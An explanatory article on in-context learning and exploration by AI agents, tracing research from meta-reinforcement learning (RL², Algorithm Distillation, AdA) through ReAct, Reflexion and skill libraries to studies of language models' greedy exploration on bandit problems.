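# Whether AI agents can learn an unfamiliar task by exploring it

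## What it means for an agent to learn a task in context

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. The model writes an action, software carries it out and returns the result as text, and the model writes its next action. These agents now fix software, operate websites and search archives. Most of their ability comes from training, in which a developer adjusts the model on vast amounts of text and practice problems. But some tasks depend on facts that no training material contains. To succeed at these tasks, an agent must find the facts while it works by trying actions, reading the material available and observing the results.

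Suppose a wholesaler asks an agent to book a delivery for order 5512 on 3 March 2026. The wholesaler's staff wrote the booking tool, and nothing about it has ever appeared online. The agent sees only a one-line description, "books a delivery slot", with no list of the tool's inputs.

The agent first calls the tool with no arguments and gets an error saying that the field `ref` is missing. That looks like an order reference, so the agent passes 5512 and adds a date. The tool returns another error because it has no date field, only `slot`, which takes a whole number. Many programs number the days of the year from 1 January, which would make 3 March day 62, so the agent tries 62. The tool provisionally holds 3 April. If day 62 is 3 April, then day 1 must be 1 February, perhaps because the company's financial year starts then, and 3 March is day 31. The agent releases the April hold, sends 31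 and gets the right date.

A model's *weights* are the numbers inside it that training sets, and they normally stay fixed once people put the model to use. Its *context* is the text available to it while it works, which consists of the instructions, its own past actions, the results and any notes. The agent in this story behaved differently at the end than at the start, although its weights were the same. A change that comes from the context alone is called *in-context learning*. The *environment* is whatever the agent acts on and gets results from, which here is the booking tool and the records behind it. The *harness* is the software between the model and the environment. It passes the calls along, pastes the results into the context, and controls what the model can see, do and keep.

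*Exploration* means acting to gain information, even if that means giving up immediate success, and *exploitation* means acting on what already looks best. The empty first call was pure exploration, since it had no chance of booking anything. The last call was exploitation, and the call with 62 was some of each, as real actions often are. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025), an early report on a set of games without instructions, similarly divides a player's actions into those that probe for the rules and those that apply a strategy. *Toolcompass* (2026), a paper on training agents to use tools, points out that needless trial calls use up the limited number an agent gets and can make it fail a task it could have solved. But trial calls may be the only way to learn what an unfamiliar tool does.

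The wholesaler is invented, but its problem is common enough that researchers have built a test for it. *OpaqueToolsBench* (Hallinan, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) took simple tools, such as one that fetches the weather, replaced their names with labels like `function_1` and deleted the names of their inputs, leaving only a description. Agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5 (a model of August 2025) and a smaller version of it scored 0 because they kept calling the tools with no inputs. The researchers then added an "editor", a second model call that read each attempt with its error messages and rewrote the tool's documentation before the next attempt. The editor never saw the correct answer. Accuracy rose to 0.86, compared with 0.95 with the true documentation, and GPT-5 needed fewer than three rounds of rewriting on average. The errors therefore contained most of the information the agents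 lacked. However, the agents did not learn the tools unaided in a single run, because the harness determined when the system stopped to reflect and supplied the editor to do it.

### How a result changes the next action

A language model takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, appends it to the sequence and repeats. When the model's weights are fixed, only the input can change the probabilities.

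Hallinan and colleagues describe a tool call in two stages. The model first draws its output *s* from P(*s* | *q*, *T*), where *q* is the user's request and *T* the descriptions of the tools. If that output contains a tool call *c*, the harness executes it and appends the result *r* to the context. The model then draws its next output from P(*s′* | *q*, *T*, *c*, *r*). P is the same function both times, but the second draw is also conditioned on the call and its result. The model was unlikely to write 31 until the tool returned "3 April", which made 31 the obvious choice. Earlier results also stay in the context, which is why the last call still has the right `ref`.

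The learning therefore lasts only as long as the text remains in the context. If the wholesaler closes the session and opens a new one, the agent may well begin with the empty call again.

A model's weights normally stay fixed while it is in use, but some late-2026 research describes exceptions. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) covers a November preprint in which a model with 27 billion weights edited some of them itself. Its best edit raised accuracy on unseen maths problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. The result was for one model family, and the newspaper found no independent replication. Google Research has described a "sleep" phase that moves what a model learned during use into its weights, though Search Engine Journal's *Google's Next Update Won't Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* treats it as a design that has not shipped.

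### Counting evidence in bits

Information theory uses bits to measure how much the booking agent had to find out. One bit is the information gained from the answer to a question with two equally likely answers. Finding the right one of *N* equally likely possibilities takes log₂ *N* bits.

Suppose the tool might number its days by any of 16 rules, all equally likely as far as the agent can tell. Finding the right one takes log₂ 16 = 4 bits of information. A yes/no test yields at most 1 bit, and only when both results are equally likely beforehand. Asking "Is the rule among these eight?" meets that condition, and four such tests, each halving the remaining rules, identify the right one. Asking "Is it rule 7?" yields only about 0.34 bits on average, because the answer has a 15 in 16 chance of being no. An agent that tests one rule at a time will also find the right one, but it explores much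 less efficiently, needing 8.4 tests on average instead of 4.

A result with more than two possible values can provide more than one bit of information. The call with 62 returned a date, and if each of the 16 rules would have produced a different date, that single result provided all 4 bits needed to identify the rule.

Now let training have a say. Perhaps the model has seen a great deal of scheduling software, and this makes one rule 50% likely and leaves the other 15 to share the rest, at 1/30 each. The uncertainty that remains is the average of log₂(1/*p*) over the rules, each weighted by its probability *p*:

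½ × log₂ 2 + 15 × (1/30) × log₂ 30 ≈ 0.5 + 2.45 = 2.95 bits

Training has removed about 1.05 of the 4 bits of uncertainty before the agent uses the tool, and exploration has to remove the other 2.95. The agent would test the favoured rule first and start halving the remaining rules only if that fails, which takes just under three tests on average. Prior knowledge and exploration both reduce uncertainty about the rule, so their contributions can be added.

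If the favoured rule is wrong, the true one had a starting probability of 1/30, and the agent needs log₂ 30 ≈ 4.9 bits of information to identify it, more than if it had known nothing. The booking agent had this problem because numbering from 1 January was familiar but wrong. *Teaching LLMs to Learn Tool Trialing and Execution through Environment Interaction* (2026) describes a model that called a function named `search()` too readily, probably because that name is common in training data. A model that had first tried out its tools made the correct call.

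The calculation also makes the task look easier than it is in practice, because no real agent starts with a list of 16 possible rules. The bits also measure the information in a result, which may be much more than the model learns from it. An agent that reads "3 April" and simply tries 63 has received the same evidence as one that works out the offset.

### What goes when the context goes

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and its reasoning tends to get worse before it reaches that limit. Harnesses therefore shorten the context during long tasks, usually by *compaction*, which replaces a long context with a shorter summary. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. When the conversation passes a set length, the harness asks the model to summarize all of it, and from then on the model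 sees the summary instead of the conversation. *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) reports that compaction removes 90–99% of the tokens, with no guarantee that two runs keep the same information.

The summary "booked order 5512 for 3 March" would be accurate but wouldn't help the booking agent with the next order. *KVMem* (2026) makes the general point that two different histories can be reduced to the same summary, which then can't be used to answer any question that depends on the difference between them. The harness has to compact the history before those questions come up.

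Tirmazi and colleagues measured an extreme case. They put 15,000 web addresses into the context of Claude Opus 4.8, had a commercial compaction service summarise them, and then asked whether particular addresses had been on the list. The compaction prompt included a warning that such questions would follow. With the full list in context, the model answered 2% of the questions wrongly. After compaction, it answered 50.5% to 55.5% wrongly across three runs, about the rate expected from guessing. The model's summaries described what sort of addresses were on the list. They came to about 14,000 bits, less than one bit per address, so some loss was unavoidable. But a Bloom filter of that size, a standard compact record for answering such questions, gives wrong answers to only about a third of them.

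Real work seldom requires 15,000 arbitrary facts, and compaction does far less harm on more ordinary tasks. In *You don't need long context*, Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on six benchmarks of long tasks, using harnesses that compacted early and often. Accuracy ranged from 3.7 points below to 5.6 points above what the same models reached with their full history. When the harness discarded the conversation after every action and carried over only a short written state, Opus 4.5 scored 70.2% on a set of real software bugs, compared with 70.0% when it kept everything. This is strong evidence that agents rarely need the whole transcript in view, but it may be weaker evidence about unfamiliar tasks. The bugs come from popular public projects, so the model's weights may already contain part of what the agent needs, and compaction doesn't affect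 the weights. If compaction drops a rule that exists only in one wholesaler's tool, the agent can't recover it from its weights.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes agent memory as structured note-taking, in which the agent writes notes to storage outside its context and can read them later, even in another session. One line, "slot = days counted from 1 February", would save the booking agent three calls on every future order. But the notes contain only what the agent thought worth writing down. Belcak and colleagues give the example of an agent that watches a long series of coin tosses and must later report one of them. If it keeps only a fixed-size summary, it will eventually fail. A harness that logs every message and lets the agent search the log solves the problem, provided the agent knows to look.

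Notes also preserve mistakes. In another part of their test, Hallinan and colleagues gave agents four chess tools, each strong in one phase of the game and random in the others. The editor's note on the opening specialist recommended it for endgames. GPT-5 picked the right tool for 23.5% of moves without notes, about the rate expected by chance. It picked the right tool for 40.1% with the editor's notes and 64.4% with the true descriptions.

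### When a better score is not learning

If an agent scores higher on its fifth attempt than on its first, we can conclude that it learned in between only after ruling out three other explanations.

An agent that succeeds after exploring a task may already have known how to do it. Its training could have covered the tool, or one so similar that the agent would have succeeded without the trial calls. Researchers guard against this by using material they wrote or disguised, and by running the same system without the earlier experience. Even with these checks, it can be unclear how much the agent learned. The agents in *OpaqueToolsBench* started from 0 because they passed no inputs, but a model that calls a weather tool without inputs may still know that such tools need a city. A simple hint to pass an input might have produced part of the gain.

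An agent can also succeed more often simply because it gets more tries. With 16 possible rules, an agent that picks one at random each time and remembers nothing has a better than even chance of hitting the right one within 11 attempts. Its chance of success keeps rising with more attempts, even though it learns nothing. In ARC Prize's contest on its preview games, one entry used 278,158 actions to finish 12 levels, and the organisers admitted that brute force could beat a few of the game designs. Evaluators can account for this by counting actions as well as successes, or by giving a system without memory the same number of tries for comparison.

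The third possibility is that the agent succeeded by luck. When a model picks its words partly at random, one good run is weak evidence of learning, and the best of many runs is even weaker. Repeating the test helps rule out luck, as does examining what the agent did. Hallinan and colleagues checked how many of the inputs in each call had exactly the right name and value, reasoning that an agent would not get those right by accident.

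An evaluator could easily test the booking agent by asking it, in the same session, to book 10 April. If it sends 69 on its first try, it has a rule, because luck and extra tries would not plausibly explain the answer. The evaluator could then give the request for 3 March to a fresh copy with an empty context. If the copy sends 62, the model did not know the rule beforehand.

Published experiments are rarely that clean, and their results changed considerably during 2026. The first question for these experiments is whether an AI agent can learn enough from its own actions during a task to do something its training did not prepare it for. If it can, the second question is whether what it learns, combined with what it already knew, determines whether it completes an unfamiliar step or gets stuck.

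## The first systems that learned by trial without changing their weights, 2016–2023

The earliest agents of this kind were small neural networks that played slot machines and walked through mazes. They did not use language, and researchers trained them solely to learn from their own attempts. After 2020, researchers got similar behavior from general language models. Nobody had trained these models to explore, so researchers wrote loops that made them act, look at the result and try again.

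### Learning to learn from reward

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a network acts in an environment and receives a number called a reward, and an algorithm adjusts the network's weights to make rewarded actions more likely. This takes a lot of practice. Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) noted in *RL²* that the best Atari-playing programs of the time needed tens of thousands of *episodes*, or complete attempts at a task, for each game. That is nearly 40 days of continuous play, compared with two hours for a human player. The researchers attributed the gap to the programs' lack of the prior knowledge that people bring to a new game.

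Their design has a slow learner and a fast one. The fast learner is a recurrent network, which carries an internal state (a list of numbers) from each step to the next. At every step it receives the new observation, its own last action, the reward and a flag that marks the end of an episode. The training software draws a random task, lets the network play several episodes of it, and clears the internal state only before drawing the next task. The slow learner is an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm that adjusts the network's weights to raise the total reward over all the episodes of a task.

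The total reward covers several episodes, so a network can benefit from searching a maze in the first episode and walking straight to the target in the second. Training therefore favours exploration, although nobody has specified how to explore. After training, the weights stay fixed, and the network stores what it learns about a new task in its internal state, which serves the same purpose as a language model's context. Researchers call this *meta-reinforcement learning*, which means training a model across many tasks so that it learns how to learn a new one from its own attempts. The survey *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the development from RL² to much larger agents. Other researchers later applied the idea to language models.

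Duan and colleagues first tested their network on *bandits*, rows of slot-machine arms with unknown payout rates. The player has to divide a limited number of pulls between finding the best arm and using it. With 10 arms and 100 pulls, the trained network collected an average total reward of 83.5. The Gittins index, a method that mathematicians designed for this problem, collected 82.8, and random pulling collected 49.9. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, the network collected 438.9, less than the Gittins index's 463.7. The researchers then trained the same kind of network to copy the Gittins index's choices, and it caught up. This showed that the network could represent a better strategy than the one it had learned from reward.

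The network was trained on 1,000 small mazes and tested on 1,000 others. When it reached the target, it took an average of 52.4 steps in the first episode of a new maze and 39.1 in the second. The average was between 42.6 and 43.9 in the third to fifth episodes, so the improvement stopped after two episodes, the most the network had been given per maze in training. Occasionally it searched the maze again instead of returning to a target it had already found. These numbers come from the best of several training runs, and results varied a lot between runs.

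*Learning to reinforcement learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016) presented much the same design the same month, and included an experiment in which exploring meant giving up immediate reward. Of eleven arms, nine gave a reward of 1 and one gave 5. The last arm gave at most 1, but the size of its reward identified the best arm (a reward of 0.2 meant arm 2). The network had five pulls. On the first pull, guessing among the ten ordinary arms earned 1.4 on average, while the informative arm earned only 0.55. The trained network pulled the informative arm once and then the best arm four times, for an average total of 20.55. The first pull provided the log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits needed to identify the best arm. The network did not have to discover within those five pulls that the last arm was informative, because that was true in every training task.

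Wang and colleagues also tested the network with the reward removed from its input, a check that later work often skipped. Its bandit scores fell to chance, so it had been relying on the results of its actions. In another comparison, networks trained on pairs of arms with linked payouts (if one paid with probability *p*, the other paid with probability 1 − *p*) did very well on new linked pairs, but this training hurt them on unlinked pairs. The booking agent had the same trouble with days numbered from 1 January.

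### Algorithm Distillation, step by step

In *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (2022), Laskin, Wang and colleagues applied the idea to the transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and trained it by prediction instead of reward.

The researchers first trained a standard reinforcement learning algorithm from scratch on one task until it had mastered the task, and saved every observation, action and reward in order. Each history therefore ran from early mistakes to expert play. They repeated this on many tasks, which produced 2,000 histories for simple grid rooms and 4,000 for a three-dimensional water maze.

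Next they train a transformer to predict the recorded learner's next action. If *h*ₜ₋₁ is the history so far, *o*ₜ the current observation and *a*ₜ the action that the learner took, training minimises

L = −Σ log P(*a*ₜ | *h*ₜ₋₁, *o*ₜ)

over all steps and tasks. A language model trains on nearly the same objective, with words in place of actions. The difference lies in the data. Each stretch of history spans several episodes, and the learner improves along the way. A transformer that merely repeated the level of play in its context would predict badly, since the next action usually comes from a slightly better player. Accurate prediction requires it to work out what the improvement would be.

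Finally, the transformer gets a new task, with its weights frozen and its context empty. After each action, the software appends the action and its result to the context. At first the context looks like a beginner's record, and the most likely continuation is the play of someone who has learned a little from those attempts. The transformer produces that play, which is also added to the context, so its performance improves.

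The transformer's reward rose in every environment tested. In *Dark Room*, one of these environments, the agent stands on a 9×9 grid, knows its own position and must find an invisible goal that gives a reward of 1. On the grid tasks, the transformer matched an RL² agent trained for a billion steps, and in the water maze it came within 13% of that agent. It needed less experience of a new task than the algorithm it had learned from, although that algorithm ended with a slightly higher reward. A second transformer, trained in the same way but only on expert play, failed to explore or learn in most of the environments. The first transformer's learning became nearly optimal only when its context held two to four episodes, because a shorter context cuts off the evidence of improvement.

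In *Dark Key-to-Door*, the agent must find an invisible key and then an invisible door on a grid of 81 squares, which gives 81² = 6,561 possible tasks. Fewer than 2,000 occurred in training, so most of the test tasks were unseen. But the moves, the grid and the order of key and door were the same as in training, so the agent only had to find two squares, or about 12.7 bits of information.

A bandit experiment tested the transformer on a task that differed more from its training data. In training, the reward was under the odd-numbered arms 95% of the time, and the researchers reversed this in the test to favour the even-numbered ones. The transformer had trained on the histories of upper confidence bound (UCB), a hand-designed algorithm that gives extra credit to arms it has tried less, and it scored nearly as well as UCB. RL² failed when the odds were reversed, though it coped with the familiar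 ones. This is the paper's best evidence for real learning, because the transformer had to use its own results to overcome a misleading habit from training. However, it was already familiar with bandit problems.

### Exploring without being taught to

*Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Xie and colleagues, 2023) introduced the *Decision-Pretrained Transformer*, which does not train on histories of improvement. Each training example consists of some past interactions with a task, a situation in that task and the best action in that situation, so the best action must be known for training. At test time, the model has only its own interactions with the task.

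The model explores even though it isn't explicitly trained to. On a five-armed bandit, a well-trained model with an empty context gives each arm about a 20% chance of being the best, and the software draws an arm from those probabilities. If the results then make arm 3 look 60% likely to be the best, the agent pulls it about 60% of the time and keeps testing the others. This is *posterior sampling*, an old statistical method in which a player acts on each hypothesis in proportion to its probability given the evidence. On five-armed bandits, the model matched both UCB and Thompson sampling, the classical version of the method. Lee and colleagues proved that a slightly modified form of their model is exactly equivalent to posterior sampling if it has fitted its training distribution perfectly.

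They also tested the model in a 10×10 version of Dark Room, with 20 goal positions held out of training. When the context held a record of random wandering that had earned a reward of 1.1 on average, the model earned 61.5. If the wandering had happened to reach the goal, the model went straight there. With no record to start from, it solved the new rooms faster on average than Algorithm Distillation. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm starting from scratch made no significant progress in 40 episodes.

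Their theory makes it possible to say how much the training tasks matter. *Regret* is the reward an agent loses compared with perfect play. Over *K* episodes, the expected regret grows no faster than about

C × H^(3/2) × S × √(A × K)

where *H* is the number of steps in an episode, *S* the number of possible situations and *A* the number of actions. Because *K* is under a square root, the bound on the loss per episode shrinks as experience accumulates. *C* is the largest ratio between a task's probability in the test and its probability in training. If some task is ten times commoner in the test than it was in training, *C* is at least 10 and the guarantee is ten times weaker. For a task that never occurred in training, *C* has no finite value and the guarantee disappears. The 20 held-out goals were tasks of exactly this sort, and the model found them anyway, so the bound is too gloomy about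 close neighbours of the training tasks. It offers no comfort about distant ones.

### AdA and a world with hidden rules

Earlier agents had mostly had to find a location or a payout. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team had an agent, AdA, discover the rules as well. AdA moves through a simulated three-dimensional world, which it sees through a camera. Each task has its own rules for what happens when objects meet. For example, when a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, both might vanish and leave a purple cube. The software can hide some or all of a rule, so the agent has to combine objects to learn it, and a wrong combination may use up an object it needs.

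The team trained the agent with RL², but used a transformer as the memory and a much larger pool of 25 billion tasks. An automatic curriculum picked tasks near the limit of the agent's ability. Each attempt lasted 10 to 40 seconds. The agent kept its memory across attempts at the same task but lost it between tasks.

On 1,000 unseen tasks from the same generator, extra attempts raised AdA's score on more than 80% of them. It typically tried combinations in the early attempts, found a solution and then carried it out more quickly. The team also built 30 tasks by hand and gave them to human players as well as AdA. Median scores improved with practice for both, and on most tasks AdA's improved at least as steeply as the players'. The players reported lag, which may have lowered their scores.

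AdA failed at a few tasks. One that people could solve, *Spacer Tool*, requires the player to use one object to move another. The team notes that such situations are extremely rare in the training world. AdA could discover which of countless object rules applied to a task, because training had taught it that objects combine and that finding out how is worth the time. But using an object as a tool was a different kind of discovery. More variety in training did help, since agents trained on the pool of 25 billion tasks adapted better than agents of the same size trained on 200 million.

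### General language models and ReAct

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) described GPT-3, an OpenAI language model with 175 billion weights. When a person put a few worked examples of a task into the prompt, the model could often handle a new case correctly without any change to its weights. Researchers call this *few-shot* learning, and it made in-context learning famous. But someone else had to supply the examples. Laskin and colleagues distinguished between learning from a prompt and learning by trial and error, and remarked that the second had been demonstrated much less often.

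*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) describes a harness that lets a language model write actions, which go to the environment, and *thoughts*, which don't affect the environment but stay in the context for later steps. The model might write that it needs a pepper shaker and that a cabinet is a likely place to find one, then open a cabinet, read what is inside and revise the plan. The researchers used PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion weights, and kept the weights frozen. The prompt contained one to six examples of complete attempts, written by people.

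The main result came from ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. With one or two examples in the prompt, ReAct beat systems trained on thousands of tasks by 34 percentage points. The paper also includes an early comparison of knowledge from training with knowledge found during the task. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require two or more Wikipedia articles, the model got 29.4% right by reasoning from memory and 27.4% when it could search Wikipedia. Taking the majority of 21 answers from memory raised accuracy to 33.4%. Combining the two sources helped slightly more. The best method searched first, fell back on the majority vote if the search ran out of steps, and reached 35.1%. On a test of checking factual claims, the best combination scored 64.6%, compared with 60.4% for the vote alone.

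ReAct and the model answering from memory failed in different ways. In a sample of wrong HotpotQA answers that Yao and colleagues read, invented facts accounted for 56% of the failures from memory and none of ReAct's. But access to the facts didn't help ReAct much when it didn't know what to look up next. Of its failures, 23% followed a search that returned nothing useful, and 47% were errors of reasoning, which included getting stuck repeating the same step.

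*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) varied the examples and the thoughts in the prompt, and traced the ALFWorld success to how closely the examples resembled the task. Even swapping in synonyms affected the results. If that is right, people had given the agent most of the plan, and it learned little more by acting than where objects were.

### Reflexion and the signal of failure

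ReAct learns within one attempt and then starts afresh. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) carries written notes from one attempt to the next. An evaluator judges each attempt. After a failure, the model reads the record of the attempt and writes a short note about what went wrong and what to do instead. The harness then resets the environment and puts the latest notes, three at most, into the context for the next attempt.

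With GPT-3 as the model, this agent completed 130 of 134 ALFWorld tasks over a dozen rounds. Comparison runs with the same fresh starts but no notes stopped improving between the sixth and seventh rounds. Shinn and colleagues put the gain at 22 percentage points. Neither extra tries nor ReAct's examples can explain this gain, because both agents had them. But each retry took place in the same house, so a note could simply list the cupboards that had turned out to be empty. Recording this counts as learning, but it would not help the agent in a different house.

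On HotpotQA, the researchers also tested whether a written reflection helped more than putting the previous attempt into the context. The reflection added another 8 percentage points. Evidently, a model can gain from spelling out what the evidence means even when that evidence is already in its context.

All of this depends on knowing that an attempt failed. In ALFWorld, the game signalled when a task was complete, and a hand-written rule ended attempts that exceeded 30 actions or got the same response to the same action more than three times. On HotpotQA, the harness compared each answer with the correct one and let the agent retry only the questions it had got wrong. The agent never saw the correct answer, but this check still helped it greatly, because it knew when to revise an answer and could never replace a right answer with a wrong one. Outside a test, there is no answer key to make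 this check possible.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, had models review and correct their own reasoning without outside feedback. The models struggled to improve their answers and sometimes made them worse. This contradicts the more ambitious reading of Reflexion, in which a model improves just by thinking over what it did. It doesn't contradict the ALFWorld result, since an agent that explores is supposed to get its feedback from the environment. Programming is an intermediate case. Reflexion solved 91% of the problems in HumanEval, a set of short coding exercises, compared with 80% for GPT-4, the previous best. The model wrote the tests that provided its feedback, but a computer ran them, and a program that crashes is evidence from outside the model.

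### Skills, insights and reused successes

*Voyager* (2023) used GPT-4 to play Minecraft, a game about gathering materials and building things from them. The model chose a goal, wrote a small program to achieve it, ran the program in the game and revised it after reading the errors. It saved successful programs in a skill library so that later programs could call them. The agent outperformed those it was compared with at discovering new items, progressing to advanced tools and crossing varied terrain. It could also use its library on unseen tasks in a new world.

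Minecraft, however, is one of the most thoroughly documented games, and GPT-4 had learned from text like the guides and recipe lists that fill the web. It hardly needed to discover that a pickaxe takes sticks and planks, or that diamonds are worth looking for. It still had to find out where things were and whether its code ran. *Voyager* is good evidence that an agent can accumulate working solutions without any change to its weights, but weak evidence that it can learn the rules of an unfamiliar world. A version with scrambled recipes would have been more informative. AdA's tasks had rules that nobody had written down, but it could do nothing outside the world it was trained in.

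*ExpeL* (2023) addressed a limitation of Reflexion, whose notes applied only to a single task. Its agent first gathers experience on a set of training tasks and extracts general insights from it in ordinary sentences. It then works on different tasks with those insights in its context. It outperformed both ReAct and an agent that acted without writing thoughts, and insights from one set of tasks could also help with another. All the insights fitted into the context at once, but an agent that kept learning for long enough would need a way to look up the relevant ones.

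Later work kept these stores of experience but dropped some of the components around them. *Self-Generated In-Context Examples Improve LLM Agents for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025) has an agent save its successful attempts and reuse them as worked examples on new tasks. This raised success from 73% to 89% on ALFWorld, from 55% to 64% on Wordcraft (a game about combining ingredients) and from 75% to 79% on InterCode-SQL, which tests database queries. Critics of ReAct had complained that its success depended on examples that closely resembled the task. This method also relies on such examples, but the agent collects them itself. It can collect them only on tasks it already sometimes solves, and it has to be told which attempts succeeded.

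In *Contextual Experience Replay* (2025), an agent that operates websites similarly condenses its past runs into notes on how a site works and how to do common tasks on it. The harness gives the agent the relevant notes for each new request.

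## Tests of exploration on simple choice problems, 2024–2026

Harnesses like Reflexion let a general language model use what it had found out, but people had written the loop that made it try again and review its results. It was unclear whether the model would choose to explore on its own. From 2024, researchers tested this on the bandit, the slot-machine problem that Duan and colleagues had used in 2016. The player only has to notice that it knows too little about some of the arms, which requires no facts about the world and no long plan.

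### Regret and two ways of choosing

In the simplest bandit, each arm *a* pays 1 with a fixed probability μ(*a*) and otherwise pays 0. Each pull gives information about only one arm. If μ* is the payout rate of the best arm, the regret after *T* pulls (the reward lost compared with always playing that arm) is

R = T × μ* − Σ μ(*a*ₜ)

where *a*ₜ is the arm chosen on pull *t*.

The *greedy rule* is to pull the arm with the highest average so far. The *upper-confidence-bound* rule, or UCB, whose play Laskin and colleagues' transformer learned to imitate, picks the arm with the highest value of

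average reward + √(2 ln *t* / *n*)

where *t* is the total number of pulls so far and *n* is the number of pulls of that arm. The second term is a bonus that shrinks each time the player pulls the arm and slowly grows while the player leaves it alone.

Suppose that after 11 pulls, arm A has succeeded on 6 of 10 pulls and arm B has failed on its only pull. The greedy rule stays with A, whose average is 0.6. Under UCB, A scores 0.6 + √(2 ln 11 / 10) ≈ 1.29 and B scores 0 + √(2 ln 11 / 1) ≈ 2.19, so the player tries B again. If B fails twice more, its score drops to 1.31, below A's 1.32, and the player goes back to A. B's bonus grows while the player pulls A, so the player will eventually try B again.

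This matters if B is the better arm. If A pays 60% of the time and B pays 70%, B had a 30% chance of failing on its only pull. The greedy rule never tries B again, because B's average stays at 0 and A's stays above 0 once it has paid. The player loses an average of 0.1 per pull, or about 100 over the next 1,000 pulls.

### GPT-4 and the five buttons

Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the 13-billion-weight version of Meta's open model Llama 2, all from 2023. The hard version of the problem had five arms, one of which gave a reward 60% of the time and the others 40%. The easy version had four arms, one of which gave a reward 75% of the time and the others 25%. Each prompt described the problem and gave the history of play, and the models' weights stayed fixed.

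The researchers made 32 prompts by combining five either-or choices. The prompt described the arms, or options, as buttons to press or advertisements to show. Its wording was neutral or hinted at the need to balance exploration and exploitation. It gave the history as a list of every round or as a summary of each arm's number of pulls and average reward. It asked the model to name one arm or to give probabilities from which the software drew an arm. It also asked the model to answer at once or to reason step by step first. The researchers also varied the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model picks its words. Because GPT-4 was slow and expensive, they tested it with only ten representative setups on the hard button problem, with ten runs of 100 rounds for each setup.

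Total reward is too noisy to separate good players from bad ones in so few runs. The researchers therefore counted *suffix failures*, runs in which the player never chooses the best arm again after a certain round. A player that has stopped choosing the best arm can't learn that it is the best, so extra rounds don't help. The table shows the share of runs in which the player never chose the best arm in the second half of the run, and the share of rounds in which the player chose the arm with the highest average reward so far.

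| Player | Suffix failures | Greedy choices |
|---|---|---|
| UCB | 2% | 76% |
| Greedy rule | 48% | 100% |
| GPT-4, basic prompt | 50% | 52% |
| GPT-4, step-by-step reasoning only | 50% | 78% |
| GPT-4, summarised history only | 60% | 99% |
| GPT-4, hint to explore only | 70% | 59% |
| GPT-4, all three | 30% | 93% |
| GPT-4, all three and a reminder to reason | 0% | 69% |

Each row covers ten runs, so a 10-point difference between GPT-4's scores amounts to a single run. The gap between GPT-4 and UCB is much larger, and it did not close with time. In 20 runs of 500 rounds each, GPT-4 with the basic prompt had suffix failures in more than 60% of them. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did worse than GPT-4.

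GPT-4 explored adequately only in the setup in the last row. The reminder mattered because GPT-4 did not reliably reason step by step when the instruction came only at the start. GPT-4 also avoided suffix failures in two other setups, but in both it gave probabilities and kept playing all the arms about equally often. It earned less reward because it never settled on the best arm.

The researchers then ran the successful setup 40 times, for 200 rounds each. It had suffix failures in 3% of runs, compared with 12% when they replaced the summary with the full list of rounds. With the list, GPT-4 had to tally up to 200 results by arm before it could compare the arms. The summary gave it ten numbers, an average and a count for each arm, which the UCB formula needs. But the table suggests that the summary didn't make GPT-4 explore, since with the summary alone it followed the greedy rule almost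 perfectly. The summary probably helped GPT-4 apply a rule accurately, while the hint and the reasoning gave it a better rule to apply.

The harness generated the summary, so GPT-4 was not exploring entirely on its own. Krishnamurthy and colleagues also warn that such a summary may not exist in richer problems, where a player may meet each situation only once or twice and so have too few results to average.

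Over 200 rounds, the successful setup had a median reward of 0.54 on the researchers' scale, lower than the 0.65 for the version with the full list and the 0.70 for UCB. Settling on an arm early earns a high reward in runs where that arm is the right one, and the median does not reflect how low the reward is in runs where it is the wrong one. On the easy problem, GPT-4 mostly played greedily and did well.

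### Knowing the rule without following it

*EVOLvE* (Nie, Su and colleagues, 2024) introduced BanditBench, a larger collection of these problems, and found the same weakness when models had only the raw history. Models made significantly better choices when a bandit algorithm helped them during play, or when they were shown examples of the algorithm at work. With this help, some smaller models beat larger ones, but the models still did worse than the best algorithms.

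A model may explore badly because it doesn't know a good rule, or because it knows one but doesn't follow it. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLMs are Greedy Agents* on Gemma 2, a family of open Google models with 2, 9 and 27 billion weights. With step-by-step reasoning on ten-armed bandits, the two larger models tried an average of 6.5 arms in 50 pulls and rarely tried a new one after the first ten pulls. Without such reasoning, models of every size tried about a quarter of the arms.

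The smallest model also tended to copy earlier choices. Given made-up histories in which one arm appeared repeatedly, it chose that arm 96% of the time, even when the arm gave low rewards. The largest model did so 14% of the time, though it still favoured the best arm it had already tried.

To test separately whether the largest model could identify the right choice and whether it would make it, the researchers asked it to write out the UCB algorithm, calculate every arm's score and act on the result. Its calculation pointed to the correct arm 87% of the time, but after a correct calculation it chose that arm only 21% of the time. In 58% of cases (64% in the paper's introduction), it chose the highest-scoring arm among those it had already tried, even though it had calculated that it should try a new one.

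When the harness made the model try every arm once at the start, its regret came close to that of UCB. This is good evidence that the model could use the information well enough but didn't gather it on its own. Schmied and colleagues also trained the smaller models on bandits, which reduced their greediness without removing it.

Greediness can even help when a test is short. With 20 arms and 50 pulls, the two larger models had lower regret than UCB, which uses its first 20 pulls to try each arm once. The researchers attributed this to the short test, and with more pulls UCB would have had time to benefit from its early exploration. An agent that can take only a few actions faces the same trade-off, so trying a new option isn't always worthwhile.

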